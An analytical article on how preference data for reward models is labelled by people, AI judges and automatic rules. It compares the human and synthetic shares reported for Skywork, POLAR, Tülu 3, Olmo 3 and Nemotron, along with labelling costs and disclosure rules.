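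Outsiders cannot repeat the count without the 40 million pairs. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Skywork released the 80,000 pairs behind its first reward models but not the 40 million, and had no plans to release them at the time.

### Human labels made with models

The annotators could use search engines and leading chat models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They had to use a search engine for factual questions, and for code they asked a model to run it and check the result. They were not allowed to leave the judgment entirely to a model. Liu and colleagues write that they "still consider this process 'human annotation'".

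That is a defensible use of the term, because a person made the final decision. But models influenced nearly every step before it. They wrote notes on what a good answer should contain, and the annotators edited and then followed these notes. To save time, the team also had models mark answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect in advance. Annotators still read each answer "in general", as the paper puts it, before deciding.

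Annotations took between ten seconds and five minutes. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read two answers of ordinary length, so some annotators probably just confirmed a model's ranking. The team also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those on which annotators could not decide. The gold set therefore contains relatively few questions of taste, where human judgment seems hardest to replace.

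The paper's annotators followed a guideline for each pair, whereas most annotators of preference data give their own opinion. The paper also acknowledges that this makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences.

The team also relabelled the gold pairs by different methods and measured how often the new labels matched the old. People without LLM tools matched 81 per cent of the labels on objective questions and 76 per cent on subjective ones. LLM judges alone matched 75 and 63 per cent, and judges given human guidance and similar gold examples matched 93 and 84 per cent. This comparison favours methods that involve models, because annotators had used models to make the original gold labels. It measures how well each method reproduces Skywork's procedure, which may not always give the right label.

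### What the human work added

Liu and colleagues also measured how much each part of the process improved the reward model. They started from a model trained on the filtered seed data and added public pairs filtered in different ways. When LLM judges filtered these pairs without human examples, the average benchmark score rose by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. When people filtered them, it rose by 2.3 points. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them out, which recovered some of the benefit of human filtering with little extra effort.

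A separate experiment compared three ways of annotating. The same people labelled three different sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's score rose by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also saw the model-written notes, it rose by 1.1 points. With the full procedure, which included search engines and chat models, it rose by 3.2 points.

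Before the experiment, the team had trained a reward model on each of the three sets, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels is smaller than that, so it may be due to the choice of pairs, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to explain this way. This suggests that people added most when models helped them, and that the 2.3 points in the first experiment should not be credited to human judgment alone.

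Both experiments covered only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. The team ran one comparison over all eight. Without human-labelled examples for the LLM judges, the reward model finished at 74.2 points, compared with 79.0 for the version with human guidance. When they also included pairs with swapped labels, the scores were 74.5 and 83.0. Liu and colleagues emphasise this larger gap of 8 to 9 points, but part of it depends on the swapping. The version without human guidance also reused pairs that human labels had helped to select in the main process, so a run with no human influence might have scored lower.

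These results come from one team testing its own method on data it has not released. They also depend on which models served as judges. In the early rounds, the judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models, all far weaker than those available in late 2026. The team writes that it could not afford to use the newest reasoning models for large-scale automatic filtering.

Another of their own tests suggests that this matters. They combined all the LLM judges used during the project, including stronger ones added towards the end, and tested them on the seven benchmarks. The judges averaged 86.0, about the same as the main reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. They did better on questions with correct answers (89.6 against 83.4) but slightly worse at predicting people's votes between chatbots (75.7 against 77.3). The 0.1-point result for filtering by models alone is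 therefore weak evidence about today's judges, though it is good evidence about the ones used in that experiment.

### Reordering answers after pretraining

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University brought people in later, after a reward model had learned from text without any preference labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this method, called POLAR, in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. One language model writes two continuations of the same passage, and a different one writes a third. The reward model learns to score the two texts by the same model higher than a pair by different models. The researchers already know which model wrote each text, so nobody has to judge quality. The larger of their two reward models trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of such text, from 184 models and model versions.

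Company staff with relevant expertise then ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public datasets, such as UltraFeedback and Anthropic's early comparisons, that already included two answers per prompt. The researchers added a third from a strong model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. For a smaller group of prompts from real users, models wrote three new answers and the staff ranked them from scratch.

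Dou and colleagues describe all 150,000 examples as "manually labeled". Some of the rankings replaced a model's labels, as in UltraFeedback, and others replaced choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers. The staff may often have left the original two answers in the same order, in which case they were partly confirming existing labels.

Each ranking taught the reward model one thing: the second-best answer is closer to the best than the worst one is. The training loss for a prompt is

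loss = −log sigmoid(r(best, second) − r(best, worst))

where r is the score the reward model gives to an answer when it compares it with the best one. The 150,000 rankings contain 450,000 pairs, but the formula uses only one contrast from each ranking.

Training on the human rankings raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 66.3 per cent after pretraining alone to 74.0 per cent, in tests where it was given the best answer and had to choose between two others. Accuracy improved most in creative writing, from 64.5 to 85.5 per cent, but fell in reasoning from 92.3 to 69.2 per cent.

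Dou and colleagues conclude that the model without human rankings "fails to achieve meaningful performance". That seems harsh, because it came within half a point of an older reward model trained on more than 2.4 million preference samples from people and AI. But the model without human rankings had the advantage of seeing the best answer in each test, which someone had already identified by ranking.

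The pretraining also helped. The researchers trained another small reward model on the same 150,000 rankings without the pretraining, then used each one to improve a chat model. The chat model's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 59.5 with the reward model trained only on rankings, and to 62.6 with the pretrained one. To improve the chat model, they used 1.25 million prompts, each with an example answer from a strong model, and no human annotators.

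Dou and colleagues present POLAR as a method that needs fewer labels. Their table of the data each method needs lists 150,000 labelled samples for POLAR and about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, one of Skywork's first reward models. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that model was trained on 80,000 pairs, which is fewer than POLAR used. Forty million is the number of pairs Liu and colleagues collected for that model's successor, and people verified fewer than 500,000 of them.

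## Which pipelines take their labels from another model, and what human judgment remains in them?

Skywork AI collected human labels and used models to extend them to millions of pairs. Many developers of open models skip the human labels and ask a stronger model which answer is better, or assume that the bigger of two models wrote the better one. No annotator sees these pairs, but people still set the criteria and wrote many of the prompts, and human labels often helped train the judging model.

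### How UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as an annotator

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, the dataset that many later pipelines copied. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. If a prompt asked for an explanation of optics for a child, an accurate but technical lecture might get 5 for truthfulness and 2 for following instructions.

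The judging prompt defined each score and asked for a reason with each one. It also showed GPT-4 all four answers at once so that it would score them by the same standard. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which GPT-4 saw one answer at a time and gave it a single overall score. A reward model trained on those scores was worse at predicting people's choices on one of four test datasets (62.0 per cent against 65.2) and about as good on the others. Because the simpler method changed both the scoring and the number of answers shown, the test doesn't show whether scoring each criterion separately or showing the answers together helped.

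Human judgment played a small but influential part in UltraFeedback. The researchers chose the four criteria and wrote one example instruction for each, telling the answering models how to behave. GPT-4 then wrote ten more from each example. None of the labels in UltraFeedback itself came from human comparisons, but the best reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on it also used three older datasets, including Anthropic's human comparisons.

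### Turning scores into pairs

A developer still has to turn such scores into preference pairs, and *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a common rule for doing so. Developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had GPT-4o score four answers on much the same criteria as UltraFeedback, then averaged each answer's scores. They took the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. If the averages were 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 2, the rejected answer could be nearly as good as the chosen one or far worse. Each pair rests on sixteen scores, but the developers never asked GPT-4o to choose between the two answers.

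Ai2 used 271,409 preference pairs for the smaller Tülu 3 model and 334,302 for the larger one. GPT-4o did not judge all of them. For 19,890 of the smaller model's pairs, about 7 per cent, it instead relaxed a constraint in the prompt, and an answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response, much as in the example of the lowercase ocean description.

The number of pairs also depends on how many a developer draws from the same scores. Ai2 tested versions of UltraFeedback with 64,000 and 383,000 pairs. The larger version paired the same answers in more ways, which gave about six times as many pairs without any new judging, but the two versions produced similar results.

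Ai2 also compared five judges on the same 10,000 prompts and answers. Models trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4o's labels produced the highest average, only 0.1 points above Llama 3.1 405B's, and Ai2 says it chose GPT-4o partly for price and convenience. It could apparently have used Llama, whose human annotation Meta had described, with almost no loss in quality.

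*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) avoids the waste of scoring four answers to get one pair. A reward model first predicts the quality of 30 answers to each prompt and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The two best methods then pick two answers that probably differ a lot in quality, and the judge compares only those. The researchers matched or beat older methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. They use the word "annotation" throughout, but a large language model does the annotating in their experiments.

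### Asking the judge for a choice

A developer can also show the judge two answers and ask which is better. This may reveal small differences that a five-point scale would hide. But the judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so developers run the comparison again with the answers swapped to check for this.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests its generative reward model on each pair of answers in both orders and reports the average accuracy. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 50 per cent. A developer labelling training data can instead treat a verdict that changes with the order as a tie, or drop the pair.

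Repeating a judgment several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias. A judge that favors long answers will probably favor them every time. Chen and colleagues also used repetition to find difficult pairs. They had an early version of their model judge each pair eight times, and kept the pairs it got right two to six times for further training.

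### Labels without a judge

In some recent pipelines, no person or model judges the individual pairs. The developer decides in advance that a larger model's answer will be labelled as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two answers can teach a model something even when both are worse than what that model could write itself.

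The first experiment had a deliberately trivial goal, which was to get a small Llama model to use more bold headings. The model normally wrote about six per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81, and the model made almost every word a heading. It had learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers and gone far beyond the number of headings in either.

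Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference pairs with pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, always labeling the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks without the GPT-4o costs, which they estimate at about $10,000. They acknowledge that the labels are noisy because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer.

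*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 used this method on a larger scale. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer to each of 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected one. Ai2 did this because training Olmo 3 to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but the same answers were useful when paired with bad ones. There were also too few open models that showed their reasoning to give a judge a varied pool of answers.

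The version that answers directly used 259,922 prompts, with some labels coming from the size rule and others from GPT-4.1 as judge. Another 10,000 prompts were longer conversations whose final answers came from a stronger and a weaker model. The developers list the prompts by subject and source, not by labelling method, so the list doesn't show how many pairs GPT-4.1 judged.

Before settling on this mixture, they tried different preference data on an early 7-billion-parameter model:

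| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, with newer models writing the answers | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weaker models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and GPT-4.1 together | 60.4 |

Using a newer judge and newer answering models brought no gain on its own. The developers suspect that the answers had all become so good that they differed too little in quality. Once they made sure that the rejected answers were bad, the judged pairs worked about as well as the unjudged pairs from the size rule. Combining the two kinds worked better still, but more than two thirds of the gain over the size rule came from one reasoning benchmark, so the claim that they complement each other needs more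 support.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out a weakness that extra data does not fix. Each model has habits, such as using bullet points, and with only two models these habits help to give the label away. Someone who looked only for one such habit could guess the label with an accuracy of

1/2 + 1/2 × |p(larger model) − p(smaller model)|

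where p is the share of a model's answers that show the habit. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent, the guess is right 75 per cent of the time. Training may then reward bullet points more than quality. Cui and colleagues had tried to avoid this in UltraFeedback by including models of several sizes from the same family, so that one style would appear in both good and bad answers.

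In one of Curci and colleagues' experiments, a small Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points from the original judge-ranked pairs, whose answers came from many models. When they replaced those answers with answers from a single pair of models, it lost 0.1 points on average. Adding more answering models recovered part of the gain for most of the models they tested, even without a judge, so the drop did not come only from losing the judge. These results are hard to reconcile with Ai2's, where the size rule alone added 5.7 points. The two groups used different models and prompts, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

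People influenced Olmo 3 mainly through decisions other than labelling. Staff read each candidate model's answers to a set of questions and used these "vibe tests" to help choose between versions. They almost always preferred the shorter answers, and the team accepted lower benchmark scores to get them. The team also removed chat pairs whose two answers differed by more than 100 tokens in length, because both GPT-4.1 and the size rule tended to favour long answers. It limited prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to 35 per cent of the mix, which the developers say anyone who had read those prompts for a month would have done.

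### Old human prompts with new rewards

Amazon's Rufus-Air used no new human annotation. Its last training stage took prompts from Anthropic's early comparisons and rewards from an existing Skywork model. Human work still contributed to this stage in several ways.

*Rufus-Air* reports that the developers dropped examples with empty or broken answers from Anthropic's dataset, which left 75,815 of 112,052. Training on the unfiltered prompts had made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. The old answers therefore influenced which prompts stayed in the set, although the model never trained on those answers.

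The developers also used the old preference labels, but only before training, to compare them with scores from the Skywork reward model they planned to use. On average, the model gave −4.2 to the answers Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen and −8.4 to those they had rejected, so its scores broadly matched their preferences, though averages can hide many disagreements. The gap was wider on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, but the developers rejected that dataset because the reward model proved unreliable on its harder prompts during training.

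The human labels behind Rufus-Air came from Skywork's annotators. Their judgments guided the labelling of millions of other pairs, which were used to train the reward model. Rufus-Air's developers then trained it on the reward model's scores, combined with a penalty for excessive length. None of the annotators' judgments concerned an answer that Rufus-Air had written.

### Old labels as a filter

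Chen and colleagues built RightDiff from pairs that already had labels. They had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, evaluate each pair without seeing the existing label:

1. List the differences between the answers, with quotations, and mark which ones matter.
2. Write a rubric from that list, without access to the answers themselves.
3. Compare the answers on each item in the rubric.
4. Weigh the results and name a winner.

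Hiding the answers in step 2 makes it harder for the model to invent criteria that justify an answer it already prefers. The researchers then discarded every evaluation that contradicted the old label or contained quotations that did not appear in the answers. They used 50,000 of the remaining evaluations to train RightDiff to write its own.

This filter removes pairs where Qwen disagreed with the old label instead of correcting the label, even if Qwen was right. RightDiff's training data therefore contains no examples of people preferring something that Qwen did not. Chen and colleagues give 109,000 as both the number of pairs they collected and the number left after filtering, so readers cannot tell how often Qwen and the old labels disagreed.

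The old labels were used more directly in the next stage, reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs. RightDiff received no reward unless it picked the labelled winner. If it did, the reward depended on how well its reasons matched those in the Qwen evaluation. For example, picking the labelled winner and covering half of the reasons would earn a reward of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues call the old label the "ground-truth human label", but it often came from a model. One of their four sources is Skywork's earlier collection of about 80,000 pairs, and *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labelled each part of it. A reward model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, or 73 per cent. GPT-4 labelled another 10 per cent, and the paper lists people as the annotators of the remaining 17 per cent.

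Even that 17 per cent includes few direct comparisons, if any. For 7,221 pairs, people had rated answers on qualities such as helpfulness, and the higher-rated answer was preferred. The other 6,709 came from a safety dataset with labels for whether a request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. The Skywork team turned these labels into preferences by choosing the refusal if the request was harmful and the answer that helped if it was not.

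RightDiff's other sources are just as mixed. HelpSteer3 has human preferences, but the mathematics pairs compare correct steps with wrong ones, and the code pairs compare working programs with versions containing deliberate bugs. For much of the data, the filter therefore checked whether one model agreed with another or whether Qwen could identify a known error.

### No human labels, or human labels at one remove?

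Amazon can fairly say that the last stage of Rufus-Air's training used no human labels, because nobody judged the answers the model learned from. This description is useful for working out a budget or asking whether a team without annotators could repeat the work. It also helps in tracing faults, because any bad reward came from the Skywork model rather than a careless rater.

But it is just as fair to say that Rufus-Air reuses human judgments indirectly, through a reward model. This matters for knowing whose preferences a model has learned, since a reward model can pass on its annotators' tastes and blind spots to every model trained with it. It also matters for predicting whether developers could stop buying human labels altogether. Somebody has to build the reward models that other teams reuse, and Skywork found that human labels improved its own considerably.

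If the second description included all human influence, it would make every label human, because language models learn from human writing. It is more useful to count human judgments of answers only if they trained or guided the labelling model. Even these shouldn't be added to a human share as new labels, because if ten teams used the Skywork reward model, the same annotators' work would be counted ten times.

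Neither description fits the size rule well. People's preferences may have influenced how Qwen3 32B writes, but people did not judge which answer in each pair was better. Ai2's developers exercised human judgment once, when they chose the rule for hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### What nobody outside can see in a proprietary judge

UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 can report what they asked the judges GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not how OpenAI trained those models to answer. OpenAI used human comparisons to train InstructGPT, so human labels probably lie behind its later models too. How much human judgment a GPT-4o label reflects would depend on how many human labels OpenAI used, what instructions the annotators followed and what share of the labels came from other models. Lambert's remark that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown applies to judges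 as much as to the chat models they help to train.

This also limits what Ai2's comparison of five judges can show. The judges may have given similar results because each had learned human preferences. They may also have been trained on similar data or on one another's answers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the labels reflect human preferences.

Anyone can download Qwen3 32B and test how it answers or judges, but the download does not include a list of the preference labels used to train it. Developers who use a closed model as a judge can name the exact version, as Ai2 did with GPT-4o-2024-08-06 for Tülu 3. If OpenAI ever describes the human data used to train that version, readers will know which Tülu 3 labels the description applies to.

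## Can the reported shares be compared?

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98 per cent of the alignment data was synthetic, counting supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning together. People annotated only about 20,000 items: 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 10,000 preference items from the HelpSteer2 dataset. NVIDIA trained its own judge for the model and published the human labels used to train it, so outsiders can trace the judge's labels further back than they can trace GPT-4o's.

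Most of the data in the total behind the 98 per cent figure consists of examples to imitate, which involve no judgment between answers, so the figure does not show what share of the judgments models made.

### Rebuilding the 98 per cent

NVIDIA doesn't show its calculation, but it gives the size of each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning used 800,000 programming examples and then about 200,000 examples of other tasks. Preference tuning started with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 160,000 examples. NVIDIA then ran three rounds of its own variant, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), on 300,000 examples. DPO uses only which answer was preferred, while RPO also uses the gap between the two answers' reward scores.

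800,000 + 200,000 + 160,000 + 300,000 = 1,460,000

20,000 / 1,460,000 = 1.4 per cent human, which leaves 98.6 per cent synthetic

This matches the claim. The sum may count some examples twice, because the 300,000 could include many of the 160,000, but removing the overlap would lower the synthetic share only to about 98.5 per cent. The choice of stage matters far more:

| What the total covers | Human items | Total | Human share |
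|---|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 20,000 | 1,460,000 | 1.4% |
| All stages except programming | 20,000 | 660,000 | 3.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% |
| Preference tuning, DPO and RPO sets added together | 10,000 | 460,000 | 2.2% |
| Preference tuning, if the RPO set contains the DPO set | 10,000 | 300,000 | 3.3% |
| Training set of the reward model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

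Programming examples make up more than half of the total. Without them, the synthetic share would be 97 per cent, too low for NVIDIA's claim of "over 98%". Adding another million would raise the share above 99 per cent without changing the judges or their judgments.

The figures for preference tuning assume that NVIDIA used all 10,000 HelpSteer2 items at that stage. The report lists their purpose as "reward model training and preference fine-tuning" but doesn't give a number for each. The last row is more certain, because HelpSteer2 is the only dataset NVIDIA describes using to train the reward model. The same project can be accurately described as "over 98 per cent synthetic" and as having "a reward model trained entirely on human labels".

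### How NVIDIA ranked the synthetic pairs

For prompts with a known answer, such as the training problems in the mathematics collections GSM8K and MATH, NVIDIA labelled a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. When a prompt set a rule that a program could test, such as a required format, NVIDIA used a short Python program to assign the labels.

Most prompts could not be checked this way. For early versions of the dataset, NVIDIA had an LLM judge compare two answers in both orders and kept the pair only if the verdicts matched. Later, it had the reward model score each answer and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred.

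NVIDIA made the switch after comparing the two methods on RewardBench, a public test of whether a judge prefers the better of two answers. On the hard chat questions, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, the reward model had an accuracy of 0.87 and the LLM judge 0.54, barely above chance. The gap is weaker evidence about LLM judges in general, because *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's paper on the dataset, lists two versions of GPT-4 at 0.74 and 0.75 on the same questions.

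The reward model that ranked most of the synthetic preference pairs for Nemotron-4 340B had learned from about 10,000 pairs labelled by people. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, the same model also filtered weak conversations out of the supervised fine-tuning data and selected DPO examples whose chosen answer was good in itself as well as better than the rejected one.

### Does the 20,000 include everything people made?

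NVIDIA also added existing datasets to teach particular skills, and people made much of this material. One added science and mathematics collection includes PRM800K, a set of human judgments on individual steps in mathematical solutions. Other additions are FinQA, a set of questions about financial documents, and a question-answering dataset that NVIDIA calls "human annotated".

The report doesn't say whether the 20,000 includes these. Some may be among the 10,000 items for supervised fine-tuning. Or NVIDIA may have counted only new annotations it paid for, which would make sense for reporting costs but would be a poor measure of how much of the data people made.

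The synthetic share stays above 98 per cent only if people made fewer than about 9,000 items beyond the 20,000, because two per cent of 1,460,000 is 29,200. NVIDIA doesn't give the sizes of the added datasets, so nobody outside the company can check this. The claim may well hold under the definition of "human" that NVIDIA used, but readers have to guess what that definition was.

### What has to match before two shares are compared

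Two shares can be compared only if they describe the same stage of training. Meta's figure of 10 million samples for Llama 3 covers both supervised fine-tuning and preference modelling, and Wang and colleagues complain that Meta disclosed it "without additional details". Meta's earlier figure for Llama 2, over a million, counted only comparisons, so the two figures don't show that Meta bought ten times as many preference labels for Llama 3. NVIDIA's own percentage, published in the same month as this complaint, also combines supervised fine-tuning and preference modelling.

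To be comparable, the shares must also use the same unit. HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each, or 21,362 answers. At least three annotators rated every answer, and NVIDIA kept the ratings from the three who agreed most, leaving about 64,000 sets of ratings. Each set has five scores from 0 to 4 (for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), which makes about 320,000 scores in all. Any of these numbers could reasonably be called the count of human labels. Dividing the 320,000 scores by the 460,000 examples in preference tuning would give a "human share" of 70 per cent, although the same work makes up 2.2 per cent of the pairs.

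Counting tokens instead of samples can reverse a comparison. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) lists 45,000 samples of Anthropic's early human preference data, averaging 180 tokens each, and 18,000 samples of HelpSteer3, averaging 1,052. In a mixture of the two, HelpSteer3 would supply 29 per cent of the samples but 70 per cent of the tokens. If a model had labelled one of these datasets, the human share would depend heavily on whether the developer counted samples or tokens.

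Developers also collect more labels than they use, and discard human and synthetic ones at different rates. NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, discarded about half of the human annotations collected for HelpSteer2. Banerjee and colleagues had a model judge 105,882 pairs and discarded 754 of them (0.7 per cent) because the votes were tied. If a developer collected 100,000 labels of each kind and discarded them at these rates, human labels would make up 50 per cent of those it collected but about 33 per cent of those it used.

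Human review is harder to count. At least two people reviewed every HelpSteer2 annotation. Their reviews improved the labels but added no new ones, and including them would roughly triple the number of human decisions behind the dataset. The same problem arises when people confirm a model's ranking, except that the label starts out as synthetic and the developer has to decide whether to count it as human once a person approves it.

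Preference labels from automatic checks are neither human nor AI judgments. NVIDIA groups its GSM8K pairs with its synthetic preference data, which is accurate for the model-written responses but misleading for the labels, because they came from an automatic check. A developer that trained only on such pairs could report 100 per cent synthetic data without using AI feedback.

The synthetic share also omits the human labels used to train the AI judge. The pairs that Nemotron's reward model ranked and the Tülu 3 pairs that GPT-4o scored both count as synthetic, but only the human labels behind Nemotron's reward model are public. That difference wouldn't show if the two synthetic shares were equal, so these upstream labels need to be listed separately, alongside the share.

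### From money to counts

Developers and commentators sometimes discuss labels as a share of a budget, as Scialom did for Llama 3. Human labels cost much more than synthetic ones, so their share of the budget can be much larger than their share of the examples.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human preference example and $0.0102 for a synthetic one, in tests of general helpfulness. If h is the human share of the budget, then

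synthetic examples per human example = ((1 − h) / h) × (human price / synthetic price)

Even when 90 per cent of the budget goes to human labelling, the ratio of AI to human labels is (0.1 / 0.9) × (1.30 / 0.0102), or about 14, so people label only about one example in fifteen.

| Human share of the budget | Synthetic examples per human example | Human share of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 127 | 0.8% |
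| 90% | 14 | 6.6% |
| 95% | 6.7 | 13% |
| 99% | 1.3 | 44% |

The two kinds of example reach equal numbers only when people receive about 99.2 per cent of the money.

Both prices are less certain than they look. The human price comes from a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The project cost at least $60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 conversations. Banerjee and colleagues used a figure at the low end and counted only the annotators' labour, not vendor fees or management costs. They also tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60, which would give between 11 and 17 synthetic examples for each human one under the 90 per cent budget. Lambert's upper figure of $10 would give about 109.

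The price of a synthetic example depends mainly on how many times the model judges each pair. Banerjee and colleagues had a Qwen model judge each pair 32 times and took the majority verdict. Judging cost $1,053 of the $1,068 they spent on the helpfulness data, and the rest went on writing the conversations and answers. With a single judgement per pair, the price would fall to about a twentieth of a cent, and the 90 per cent budget would buy roughly 300 synthetic examples for every human one. For summaries, which took more tokens to judge, the price was $0.0194, and the ratio would be about 7 synthetic examples to 1 human one.

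At the same prices, Nemotron's 10,000 human preference examples would cost roughly $13,000 and its 450,000 synthetic ones about $4,600, so people would account for 74 per cent of the spending but 2.2 per cent of the examples. NVIDIA's actual split was surely different, because it had at least three people rate each answer and used much larger models than Banerjee and colleagues did. But a developer could plausibly spend most of its preference budget on people and still describe its data as almost entirely synthetic.

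### Are the human labels human?

A reported human share is accurate only if the annotators did the judging themselves. Annotators paid by the task can earn more by using a chatbot to do it, and they have good reason not to mention it. If a developer reports a human share of 50 per cent but a third of the labels counted as human came from chatbots, the true share is about 33 per cent.

Researchers have measured workers' use of language models mostly for written answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise texts. They estimated from keystroke records and a program that classified the writing that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the rate might differ for tasks less suited to language models.

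In a more recent survey of researchers, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of the 100 respondents who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed AI use in their data. This figure does not show what share of the answers was affected. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 per cent had noticed AI use, perhaps because they had had more chances to see it or were better at spotting it. The paper also cites a study in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, another recruitment site, admitted to using language models for open-ended questions.

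A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found that chatbots appeared to have completed 16 per cent of the responses from Mechanical Turk, but it found very little sign of AI agents on nearly all the other platforms. Many of the suspicious responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from older, scripted bots. The study looked for software that takes part in place of a person, not for people who read a question, ask a chatbot and type in its answer, so these low rates don't contradict the higher ones.

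None of these studies measured preference labels, where chatbot use is harder to detect. The researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues relied mostly on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. A click on answer A has no writing style, and speed is weak evidence because a careless person can click as quickly as one who consults a chatbot.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) names preference labelling as one of the tasks where annotators' use of language models is most worrying, because the buyer wants human opinions, not just accurate answers. The paper proposes scoring people's answers by how much information they add to a language model's answers. Someone who copied a chatbot would add nothing by this measure, but honest annotators who shared the chatbot's opinions would also add little. A low score is therefore better evidence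 that the labels were poor value than that anyone cheated.

Ordinary quality control may not catch annotators who use chatbots. For HelpSteer2, the vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. This and clearer instructions raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. There is no evidence that HelpSteer2's annotators used chatbots. But if several annotators on another project consulted the same model, they would tend to agree with one another, and this kind of filter would favour them over annotators who made their own judgments.

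When annotators use AI openly, the developer can report it, as Liu and colleagues did for Skywork's annotators. Secret use is harder to account for because there is no measured rate that could be used to correct a developer's human share.

### What disclosure rules require

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish the number of data points in their datasets, which may be a general range, and the "types of labels used" (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). It doesn't require them to say who or what made the labels, so "preference rankings" would seem to be a sufficient answer whether the judges were doctors, crowdworkers or language models.

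Developers in California must also state whether they used "synthetic data generation", which the law defines as creating artificial data with some of the statistical characteristics of seed data. This definition fits a model writing new prompts or answers reasonably well, but it is much less clear whether it covers a model choosing between two existing answers. A developer could perhaps replace all its annotators with LLM judges without having to disclose the change under this requirement.

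The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on synthetic data that explicitly includes "AI feedback through reinforcement learning". Developers tick yes or no and name any model they used that is on the market. A separate section covers other sources, including datasets that people labelled for the developer. There, developers again tick yes or no and add a description in their own words.

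A developer that used both kinds of label would therefore disclose both, but not their proportions. The notice says developers need not reveal the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. They report the total amount of text only as one of three bands, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets.

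The template could also split preference labels across sections. Developers list public datasets in a separate section, even if a model generated the contents, so UltraFeedback would appear there and not under synthetic data. The synthetic data section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data. It is unclear from the template whether a model that corrects the labels on existing pairs is enriching data or supplying feedback.

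The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

Stanford's voluntary transparency questionnaire, which Google answered for Gemini 2.5, has no question about the human share of preference labels either. On the closest questions, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies earn points for naming their five largest sources of new human-generated data and five largest sources of synthetic data, but they don't have to say how large each source is.

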